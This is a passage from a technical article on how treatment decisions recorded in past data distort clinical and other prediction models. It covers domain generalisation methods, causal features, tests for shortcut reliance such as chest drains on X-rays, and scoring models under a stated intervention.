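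Now suppose the second hospital gives intensive care to only 20% of its asthmatics. Its recorded risk for them is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%,

compared with 6% at the first hospital. The asthma pattern is no longer stable, and a method that compares hospitals can detect this. But leaving asthma out doesn't fully satisfy IRM, because the overall death rates still differ, at 10.86% and 12.76%. If the records show who received intensive care, there is a better solution. The risks by asthma and treatment together (5%, 30%, 6% and 12%) are the same at both hospitals, so a model can use both features and satisfy the constraint. Setting treatment to "no" then gives 30%, as in the previous section.

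Even without individual treatment records, the share of asthmatics treated at each hospital would be enough to estimate the risk for untreated asthmatics. As that share falls from 96% to 20%, the risk rises by 19 percentage points, or 0.25 points for each point of treatment. Extending the line from 20% to zero raises the risk from 25% to 30%. This calculation assumes that the hospitals have similar patients, that intensive care works equally well at both, and that nothing else about their care affects survival. It also requires a record of the difference in policy. A developer who merges the two datasets without a hospital column gets a risk of 15.5% for asthmatics, which is wrong for both hospitals and for patients sent home.

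### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

These methods have a mixed record even on the problems they were designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bench, DomainBed, because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model. When they tested every method the same way on image datasets, none systematically outperformed carefully tuned ERM. Much of the progress in earlier papers had therefore depended on how the methods were compared.

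Recent results are mostly similar. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods for data that combine, for example, video and sound. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains under fair comparison. This fits their sentiment-analysis results, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it understates the gains on some other tasks. The best method led by about 5 points in recognising actions from video and sound recorded in kitchens, and by about 8 in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). Networks trained directly on the target motors reached 99.9%. The method that did best on the kitchen recordings did worst on the motors, so a developer could not have picked the best method for one task from the results of the other.

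These eight methods do not include IRM or group DRO, but *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation by Reddy and colleagues, compares both with a plain neural network. In new environments, the plain network was right in 80.9% of cases, group DRO in 79.6% and IRM in 65.5%. IRM was much less accurate even in the environments it was trained on.

One explanation is that the theory requires more training domains than developers have. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, point out that guarantees usually assume very diverse training domains or some knowledge of the new one. With only a few domains, chance can make a useful pattern look unstable or an unreliable one look stable. They argue that the methods may also discard information that a new domain would need. By contrast, averaging a network's weights from different points in training has improved on ERM by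 a large margin, and they suggest this is because averaging helps keep such information.

There is little experience with these methods in medicine. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, searched the literature up to August 2023 and found 18 papers on building clinical prediction models that would work in new populations. They report that developers rarely use causal methods in practice. One non-causal approach combined models from five American health databases. The combined model ranked patients better in a database not used to build it, but its predicted risks were still poorly calibrated there.

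### Do causal features transfer better?

Some developers use causal knowledge to choose stable features instead of letting an algorithm find them. They expect the process by which causes produce an outcome to be the same everywhere, even if the causes become more or less common. If the records contain all the direct causes of the outcome, and a new domain differs only because something has changed the features, a predictor based on those causes has the smallest possible worst-case error across changes of any size.

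Nastl and Hardt tested whether this works on ordinary tabular data. They took 16 prediction tasks, such as income, diabetes, voting and death in hospital, and held out one or more domains from each. For income, they tested on New England after training on other parts of the United States. They used published research and a doctor's advice to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causal. Obesity was "arguably causal", because treatment for diabetes can also affect weight. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes helps to cause it.

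Models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both old and new domains in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. They also lost less accuracy in new domains. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

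Part of this result reflects how strictly Nastl and Hardt defined a cause. For predicting deaths in hospital, only five of 7,491 features qualified as causal, so those models had very few inputs. But models using the broader "arguably causal" set, which had 1,445 features for that task, also did no better than models using all the features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many features labelled causal were among the least stable. In the income data, the relationship between income and both race and place of birth differed considerably between regions, while many non-causal features had almost the same relationship with income everywhere. They suspect wrong labels or unmeasured confounders. They also simulated data from

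y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a cause and r is a set of non-causal features. With s = 1 in both training and test data, using all the features worked best. When s changed to −1 in the test data, reversing the non-causal patterns, using x alone worked best.

Nastl and Hardt agree that causal features can predict better when the shift is large, and they found this in their own simulations. They claim that real datasets rarely meet the theory's assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues criticize them for not checking each feature's stability before using it, but a developer can't check stability in a new domain until outcomes from it are available.

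Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution changes between domains. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but environments with higher values of the feature have lower outcomes overall, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. IRM, V-REx and group DRO also got the direction wrong. Adding a variable that was related to the hidden confounder but did not cause the outcome helped. This could explain why extra features were useful in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) had already warned that invariant solutions are valid only if the data include every influence on the outcome that might change.

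A non-causal feature can also be stable. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) give an example in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* in which ten causes and some random noise determine an outcome. A classifier that uses the causes and a variable that closely tracks the noise has error rates of 1% and 4% in two training domains. In a new domain, the variable stops tracking the noise and the error rate rises to 49%. A classifier that uses only the causes has an error rate of 20% in every domain. The best feature to use is a consequence of the outcome that arises in the same way in every domain, which gives error rates between 3% and 5%.

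Good results in two domains don't guarantee a good result in a third, but a few labelled cases from the new domain can help. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models where causal knowledge has narrowed the choice to a few sets of features. Halving the gap in error between the best set and the alternatives roughly doubles the number of new cases needed to pick it, and no algorithm can choose reliably with fewer. Large shifts create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the domains differ greatly.

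All these tests measure accuracy on recorded outcomes, which is not enough for a hospital that plans to change its treatment policy. Such a hospital might follow Kostin and colleagues and collect a few hundred labelled cases of its own. If its doctors still send asthmatics to intensive care, the model that predicts 6% will score better on those cases. Nastl and Hardt themselves name deaths from pneumonia outside hospital as a task where causal methods may be useful.

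### What good performance under many shifts implies

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under enough different shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure the agent's mistakes by regret, the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible decisions. The shifts are local interventions or random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it.

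If the agent decides optimally under every such shift, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its payoff. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

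Decisions can reveal causal probabilities. Suppose, for example, that an infection gives people a fever 80% of the time. An agent bets on whether a patient it can't see has a fever. Someone infects the patient with probability m, and otherwise ensures the patient has no fever. The agent knows m, and the chance of fever is 0.8m, so its best bet switches from "no fever" to "fever" when m passes 0.625. An observer who knows nothing about the infection can watch for the switch and calculate 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, the probability of fever if someone infects the patient. The proof uses many such mixtures to recover the rest of the model.

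The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the environment that determines its payoff. A bet on a fever meets this condition, but a decision to send an asthmatic home does not, because it affects whether the patient dies. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions but haven't proved it.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that at least some shifts require a different decision.
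- The agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. It knows which shift has happened but can't retrain.
- The environment's probabilities aren't among a few finely balanced exceptions, such as a cause whose effects never alter the expected payoff.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge those patients' risks well without a period of trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need similar knowledge. The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce this knowledge. An agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and even unlimited records of a disease and a symptom may not determine which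 causes the other.

Scoring well on one distribution does not meet the theorem's condition either. Scoring well at a handful of hospitals also falls far short of it, though Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge. In the invented pneumonia example, a model that has learned only the asthmatics' recorded risk scores the same as one that has also learned their risks with and without intensive care, at every hospital that follows the doctors' usual policy.

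## Testing what a model relies on

A model can score well at every hospital and still depend on something its developers would reject, such as a chest tube that a doctor has already inserted. Developers can look for this kind of dependence with seven tests, described here in the order they would usually run them. A feature can fail one test and pass the next, so developers need to know what each result proves.

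### Reading the terms

The cheapest test is to read the model, if people can read it. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model has 56 of these terms. Each averages zero over the training patients, so a value above zero raises a patient's predicted risk and a value below zero lowers it. Increasing a term's value by 1 multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 2.7.

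If a feature's term isn't flat, the model uses that feature, and the term shows the direction and size of its contribution. Caruana and colleagues also fitted such a model to hospital readmissions, and found that 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk. They explain that many of these patients come in once or twice a week for dialysis and so already receive regular care.

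A flat term proves less, because the model may get the same information from a correlated feature. If developers add or remove a feature and retrain, the curves for the other features can change. Reading every term is also impractical in large models. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by importance, or by how much each contributes to one patient's risk. The other tests also work on models that people can't read.

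### Using only the suspect feature, then removing it

The next three tests are to train a model on the suspect feature alone, remove the feature when testing the full model, and retrain the model without it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) ran all three on decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which settles disputes between workers and employers.

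A worker or lawyer wants a prediction before the hearing. But researchers can rarely get the claim forms, so they train models on published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. A judgment may contain a phrase such as "claimant failed to", which reveals the outcome.

The dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the models received a short description and a summary of the facts, both extracted by language models. The summary instructions were meant to exclude outcomes, but some clues remained. A human expert read the full judgments and labelled 1,128 test claims as a win, a loss or something else. Law PhD students then read the same short texts as the models, and at least one of two annotators found language that hinted at the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 claims. Nearly all the standard classifiers did better on those 289 claims than on the others.

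The best readable model used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek review the phrases, and it flagged 200 (4%) as revealing the outcome. In the fitted model, flagged phrases were more likely than others to have very large weights. The table shows the results of the three experiments, scored by macro-F1. This measure balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the three outcomes, then averages the results. A perfect score is 100.

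| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases | Flagged phrases removed | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed | Flagged phrases removed | 61.62 |

A model that uses only the 200 phrases achieves most of the full model's performance and outscores the law students, who scored about 51. This shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the full model uses it. A score near chance would have shown that the phrases alone couldn't explain the full model's performance, although they might still have mattered in combination with other words.

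Removing the phrases at test time lowered the full model's performance by 1.42 points, which suggests that the model uses them. The drop is small, perhaps because other phrases carry the same information. A large drop can also mislead, since a model may do badly on altered text because it was not trained on such text.

The retrained model scored only 0.65 points below the original, so it didn't need the flagged phrases. A large drop would have shown that nothing else in the data could replace them. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can find genuine legal signals once the giveaway phrases are removed. That may be right, but the remaining text also comes from judgments written after the decision, and it may contain giveaways that DeepSeek missed.

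DeepSeek's flagging was rough. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently classified 30 of the phrases, they agreed on 73%. DeepSeek's labels matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. One phrase it flagged, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of wage claim, and a lawyer would know the type of claim before the hearing.

Documents written before the decision would be a better test. Watson and colleagues cite earlier research on the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when models used such documents. But these documents may lack legitimate information that the judges later considered, so the drop may not be due to leakage alone.

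### Editing one input

Developers can also change one input for one case and see whether the prediction changes. In the invented pneumonia example, changing asthma from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk from 11.4% to 6%. This proves only that the model uses asthma. If the prediction doesn't change, the model didn't rely on that input for that case, but it might for another.

Editing text is harder because a new word can change the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the editing and the search for something to edit:

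1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. A program runs the code on the training data. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
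4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the result. The program then measures how far the classifier's prediction has moved.

They tried this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical checks, including the use of negative words in contradictions. Editing confirmed that a classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine of them, while one built on its successor RoBERTa relied on six. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither classifier relied on this pattern, so a strong correlation in a dataset does not prove that a model uses it.

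For reviews labelled as positive or negative, editing confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task is about words that express sentiment. But an edit that removes one of these words and keeps the sentiment has to express it another way. An unchanged prediction therefore shows only that the model doesn't depend on that word, and the model may still rely on other sentiment words.

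UNMASK can also help repair a model. On a dataset of toxic comments, it found patterns covering six of eight demographic groups without using demographic labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups defined by these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. However, the method can't find shortcuts that can't be written as a line of code, such as topic or style. A single edit often removes several patterns, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

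Test results can also go out of date. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*DynaCF*, 2026) studied reward models, which score answers to help train language models to give better ones. They changed the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer and measured how much its scoring lead over the rejected answer changed. During training, they gave less weight to examples sensitive to these edits, which raised their smaller model's accuracy on hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%. When they measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy was 38.5%. Developers should therefore repeat reliance tests after retraining.

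Editing inputs can reveal shortcuts in an agent's actions as well as its answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematical ones. They attached an irrelevant cue, such as a label resembling a web-index reference, to the factual questions and later added it to mathematical questions that needed no search.

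On school-level mathematics, the cue raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy only fell from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test of final answers would have missed the problem. Yang and colleagues also varied how often a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, appeared with factual questions in training. When 80% of the training examples with this cue were factual, the cue raised needless searches on harder mathematics by 11.7 percentage points, but at 70% it had no effect.

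The agent made little needless use of Python when cues that suggested programming were attached to the mathematical questions. During training, it had improved greatly at factual questions but barely at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. They almost eliminated the needless searches by penalising each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The 80% threshold comes from one model and one training run per condition, so it may well differ in other settings.

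### Comparing matched cases

Developers can't easily remove signs of which hospital took an X-ray, but they can compare the model's performance on different groups of patients. The best-known case involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the errors of an existing neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The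 network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the network relies on drains, because a large pneumothorax may be both easier to see and more likely to get a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds stronger evidence from two datasets. Its models gave pneumothorax a higher probability when a drain was present, even in patients without pneumothorax.

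The problem persists in newer models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models that learn from images together with text, and all of them did better on X-rays with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained new classifiers on one such model's internal features and found a smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. The size of the gap may partly reflect labelling errors. A program had labelled the drains for patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

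A stricter design matches each case with a similar non-case, so the suspect variables no longer predict the outcome. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, did this with hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They trained a model on 17,587 images, then compared the 207 test images showing a fracture with different sets of images without one.

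| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than guessing. Nearly all of its apparent skill had come from signs of who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the case. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve the prediction.

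Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another hip-fracture model, built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used sharper images and zoomed in on the hip joint, which may have helped it detect the fractures themselves. But the Australian data also had fewer variables to match on, and a negative result only rules out reliance on the matched variables. The Mount Sinai model would also have passed if its test had matched only on age and sex.

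Whether such reliance is a fault depends on how people use the model. A model used without a doctor can predict better by using signs of which patients the hospital treated as urgent. A radiologist who already knows that a patient has fallen may count the fall twice, once from the notes and once through the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for their overlap.

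Matching can also make a model seem to rely on a shortcut more than it does. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) used notes from patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each disease was before the X-ray. The notes alone predicted pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.712. Matching patients on this probability lowered an image model's AUC for pneumothorax from 0.879 to 0.722.

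One explanation is that the model had been inferring the patient's history from the image. Another is that matching selects healthy patients whose history suggests disease, and their X-rays may be harder to tell apart from those of sick patients. Wang and colleagues therefore also kept all the images and weighted each one by

P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c),

where Y is the disease label and C is the probability estimated from the notes. If 5% of all patients have the disease but the notes give a patient a 20% chance, that patient's image gets a weight of 0.25 if the disease is present and about 1.19 if it isn't. In the weighted data, history no longer predicts disease. Performance fell by less than under matching, and the drop was statistically significant for only six of 13 labels. Some reliance on history is likely, but the matched result probably overstates it.

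### Looking inside the network

A network turns an image into successive layers of numbers, and developers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on any layer to see what information that layer contains. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to one network. The probes' confidence in pneumothorax stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers, then rose most for images that showed the disease. Among images without the disease, confidence was higher when a chest drain was present. The late rise fits earlier experiments in which networks detected small added objects in late layers and image-wide noise in early ones.

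A successful probe proves that information is present in a model, but it doesn't prove that the model uses it. Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner almost perfectly from the features of a network that was trained on everyday photographs and had never learned to detect fractures. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

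Internal features can also help when nobody knows what to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group the pneumothorax images by their features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few, so an analyst could have discovered the shortcut by comparing the groups. The same method failed on bone X-rays, where it barely separated images with metal implants from the rest. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training tends to make networks discard differences that don't affect the label, so images that a model misclassifies because of how they were taken may not form a group.

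In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent does more of this work. It identified the chest-drain shortcut from a model's internal features without being told about it. The experiment used 1,152 X-rays, half with both pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. Pneumothorax and drains are less strongly linked in ordinary records, so the shortcut may be harder to find there.

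Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, are a popular alternative. They work best for checking a suspicion, such as whether a model relies on the drain. They are less suited to finding unknown shortcuts, because a viewer has to recognise the highlighted area as a problem. Noise from a particular scanner covers the whole image, so there may be no suspicious area to highlight.

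### Why these tests don't settle the asthma case

All these tests measure whether a model uses a feature. That is enough to reveal a problem with chest drains, because a patient with an undiagnosed pneumothorax won't have a drain for it. Developers can also exclude drains by using only data from before the clinician's first action, a rule that the next section covers. That rule doesn't exclude asthma, which is on record long before then. The tests aren't enough for asthma either, because it is a legitimate input that a good model of untreated risk should use.

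In the invented example, the harmful model predicts recorded risk and the useful model predicts risk without intensive care. Changing asthma from "no" to "yes" moves the harmful model's prediction by 5.4 percentage points and the useful model's by 18. A developer who treated heavy reliance on one feature as a warning sign would reject the useful model. Removing asthma at test time is just as misleading, because on the old records it lowers the harmful model's AUC from 0.525 to 0.5 and raises the useful model's from 0.475 to 0.5.

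The direction of the effect is more informative, but only to someone who knows that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. No reliance test can show that intensive care produced the asthmatics' low death rate; showing that requires treatment records or knowledge of how the hospital worked. The term "confounder" can obscure this limitation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that some machine-learning papers use it to mean any shortcut feature, so a paper that claims to have removed confounders may not have dealt with confounding between treatment and outcome.

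### Editing the asthma term by hand

Caruana and colleagues propose that experts repair a readable model themselves, either by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This is quick and visible to everyone, and it prevents the most obvious harm, but choosing the new value is hard.

In a model of this form fitted to the invented data, with asthma as its only feature, the asthma term is −0.63 for asthmatics, and their predicted risk is 6%. Deleting the term raises the prediction to about 11%, and reversing its sign to +0.63 raises it to 18%. Their true risk without intensive care is 30%, which requires a term of +1.27. An expert who knows only that asthma is dangerous could easily reverse the sign and leave the prediction too low, at 18%.

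Editing the asthma term doesn't change the terms for its proxies, such as wheezing. Experts are also likely to edit only the terms that surprise them. Caruana and colleagues noticed chest pain and chronic lung disease because both appeared to protect patients. But treatment can also hide part of a condition's risk without making it look protective. Suppose that heart failure raises the recorded risk from 11% to 15%, but that patients with heart failure would have a 40% risk without intensive care. Experts expect heart failure to raise risk, so they wouldn't question the term, and the model would still greatly underestimate the danger of sending these patients home. To correct such terms, developers need to estimate untreated risk from treatment records or trials. They can then fit the whole model to those estimates instead of editing one term at a time.

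## Scoring a model for the decision it will inform

Developers usually compare models on a held-out test set, which consists of records kept back from training. Those records come from the same doctors as the training data, so they contain the same effects of past decisions. As the invented pneumonia example showed, the model that would send asthmatics home can score better on such a test.

### How the wrong model gets the better score

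The table compares two models by AUC and Brier score. The model of recorded risk predicts 6% for asthmatics and 11.4% for other patients, while the model of untreated risk predicts 30% and 12%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

| Patients and outcomes used for scoring | AUC, recorded-risk model | AUC, untreated-risk model | Brier, recorded-risk model | Brier, untreated-risk model |
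|---|---|---|---|---|
| All historical records | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.0965 | 0.1023 |
| Only patients who went without intensive care | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.1064 | 0.1061 |
| All patients, if nobody received intensive care | 0.432 | 0.568 | 0.1218 | 0.1160 |

The hospital wants to know which patients can safely go without intensive care, so it needs the last row. In that row, asthmatics account for 300 of the 1,380 deaths, compared with 60 of 1,086 in the records. The untreated-risk model is better on both measures.

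Scoring only the patients who went without intensive care doesn't solve the problem. Treatment didn't alter their outcomes, but only 40 of the 8,140 are asthmatics, so the two models look almost the same. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) calls the distortion in the first row "outcome bias" and the one in the middle row "selection bias".

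The untreated-risk model has a worse Brier score in the last row than in the first, even though its predictions in the last row are exactly right. The score is worse because more people die without intensive care, and asthma alone doesn't predict well which of them will die. Developers can therefore use the Brier score to compare two models under the same action, but a difference in a model's score between actions doesn't show that the model has become better or worse.

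Boyer and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated data, where they could calculate the true answer. They fitted one model that ignored treatment and another weighted to predict outcomes without treatment. On the recorded outcomes, the model that ignored treatment had the lower average squared error, 2.9 against 5.5. If nobody had received treatment, its error would have been 3.6 and the weighted model's 1.0.

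### Estimating performance under a stated action

Real records don't contain the outcomes behind the last row, so developers have to estimate the scores. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, set out a method for outcomes that develop over time, such as death within three years. They cite a review in which none of 13 studies on such predictions had assessed how well the predictions performed.

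The method has four steps:

1. Choose the action, such as never starting a drug, and use the model to predict each test patient's risk under it.
2. Stop following a patient at the point where the patient's treatment departs from that action.
3. Weight the patients who remain by the inverse of their chance of having remained, given their history up to that point. These are the same kind of weights that developers use to train a model of untreated risk. Developers need to estimate them afresh in the test data, where doctors may treat people differently.
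4. Calculate the usual measures with the weights. For calibration, compare the average predicted risk with the weighted share of patients who had the outcome, both overall and within groups of similar predicted risk. For the AUC, compare pairs of patients and multiply the two patients' weights.

For a single decision at the start, such as intensive care, the Brier score under action a is

Brier(a) = (1/n) × Σ [1(Aᵢ = a) / P(A = a | Xᵢ)] × (Yᵢ − pᵢ)²,

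where n is the number of test patients, pᵢ is the model's prediction for patient i, and 1(Aᵢ = a) again keeps only the patients who received the action.

In the pneumonia example, each of the 40 asthmatics who went without intensive care again counts 25 times. For the recorded-risk model, each of the 12 deaths among them adds a squared error of (1 − 0.06)², or 0.88, and each of the 28 survivors adds 0.06², or 0.004. Their errors total 10.7 before weighting and 268 after. The other patients, who each count 1.11 times, add 951. Dividing the combined weighted total by 10,000 gives 0.1218, as in the last row of the table.

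The formula requires consistency, ignorability, overlap and correct estimates of the chances of treatment. Boyer and colleagues point out that the method can accurately measure a model's performance even if the model is badly specified, or is an old one that its developers never intended for this action.

Hidden confounding is harder to detect because it can affect training and testing in the same way. In the earlier example of severe and mild asthma, unrecorded severity made the estimated risk 30% when the true risk was 40%. A model that predicts 30% will look perfectly calibrated, since the weighted test data also give 30%. This agreement is therefore not evidence that the records contain all the confounders.

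Keogh and Van Geloven tested their method on simulated patients. When the assumptions held, the weighted scores matched those from a dataset in which everyone had followed the chosen treatment strategy. The simpler method of scoring only the people who happened to follow it exaggerated how well the model ranked untreated patients, and made good predictions for them look badly calibrated. When the researchers broke an assumption, the weighted scores were also biased, but less so than the simpler method's in 58 of 64 comparisons.

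Sperrin and colleagues instead calculate how long each person would have gone without the disease under the chosen treatment, then apply standard measures to those times, such as the average distance between the calibration curve and perfect calibration. The result depends on the calculated times, so developers who calculate them from an assumed treatment effect should repeat the test with other plausible effects.

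### Three applications

Boyer and colleagues applied weighted scoring to two models of heart disease and stroke. The first ignored statins that people started during follow-up, and the second was built to predict risk without statins. On recorded outcomes, the first did very slightly better, with an AUC of 0.710 against 0.708. Under a policy of no statins, the weighted AUC estimates were 0.753 for the first and 0.778 for the second. The Brier scores, for which lower is better, also reversed. The first model scored 0.069 against 0.072 on recorded outcomes, but 0.109 against 0.099 under the no-statin policy. These differences are small compared with their standard errors, so the example illustrates the reversal but does not prove it.

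Keogh and Van Geloven used records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the weighted outcomes in the test data.

Ranking accuracy differed much more. The c-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.749 without a transplant but only 0.561 with one. The predictions could help doctors judge who is in most danger while waiting, but they barely distinguish patients who will do well after a transplant from those who won't. A single score on recorded outcomes would have mixed these two results.

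The clearest example of scoring methods giving different results comes from child welfare. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used the Allegheny County hotline calls described earlier to predict whether someone would report a family again within six months if the agency did not investigate. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that the agency had not investigated.

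The model trained on all calls looked better on recorded outcomes than the model of risk without an investigation. The two looked equally good among calls that were not investigated. A doubly robust estimate for all calls, which combined weights with predicted outcomes, showed that the model of risk without an investigation ranked calls better and was better calibrated. The model trained on all calls had underestimated the risk of families whom investigations had helped.

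The researchers couldn't observe what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation, so they compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. If the agency investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, it would miss nearly 50% of the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home if it used the model trained on all calls, and 27% if it used the other model. The models' AUCs for predicting removal were 0.48 and 0.62, respectively. This supports the doubly robust result, but social workers can also be wrong, and a model's scores may match their decisions partly because it was trained on the same case histories.

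The choice of outcome also affects tests of fairness. Suppose a school tutors only boys because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and everyone who receives tutoring passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will flag some boys who pass after tutoring. Measured against recorded results, it will have a higher false-alarm rate for boys, even though every prediction was correct. Coston and colleagues found a similar pattern in the hotline data. Their model of uninvestigated risk seemed badly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to receive interventions that reduced their risk. The doubly robust estimate showed good calibration.

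### When everyone above a threshold gets the intervention

Weighting fails if a fixed rule decides who gets help, because the groups that do and don't get help then have no overlap. Chen and colleagues give the example of hospitals that try to prevent readmissions by offering support, such as a follow-up phone call, to every patient with a risk index above 10.

The hospital could pause the programme, but this may mean sending its staff home or finding them other work. It could also run a randomised trial and use the control group to get an unbiased score for predictions of untreated risk, though trials are expensive and control groups are often small. Chen and colleagues show that scoring the treated group as well, and averaging the two results, creates a bias in favour of models that give low risk scores to the people whom the intervention helps most.

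Suppose a coin toss had decided who received intensive care in the pneumonia example. The recorded-risk model would have an AUC of 0.432 in the control group and 0.508 in the treated group. The average, 0.470, overstates how well the model identifies patients who can go without intensive care.

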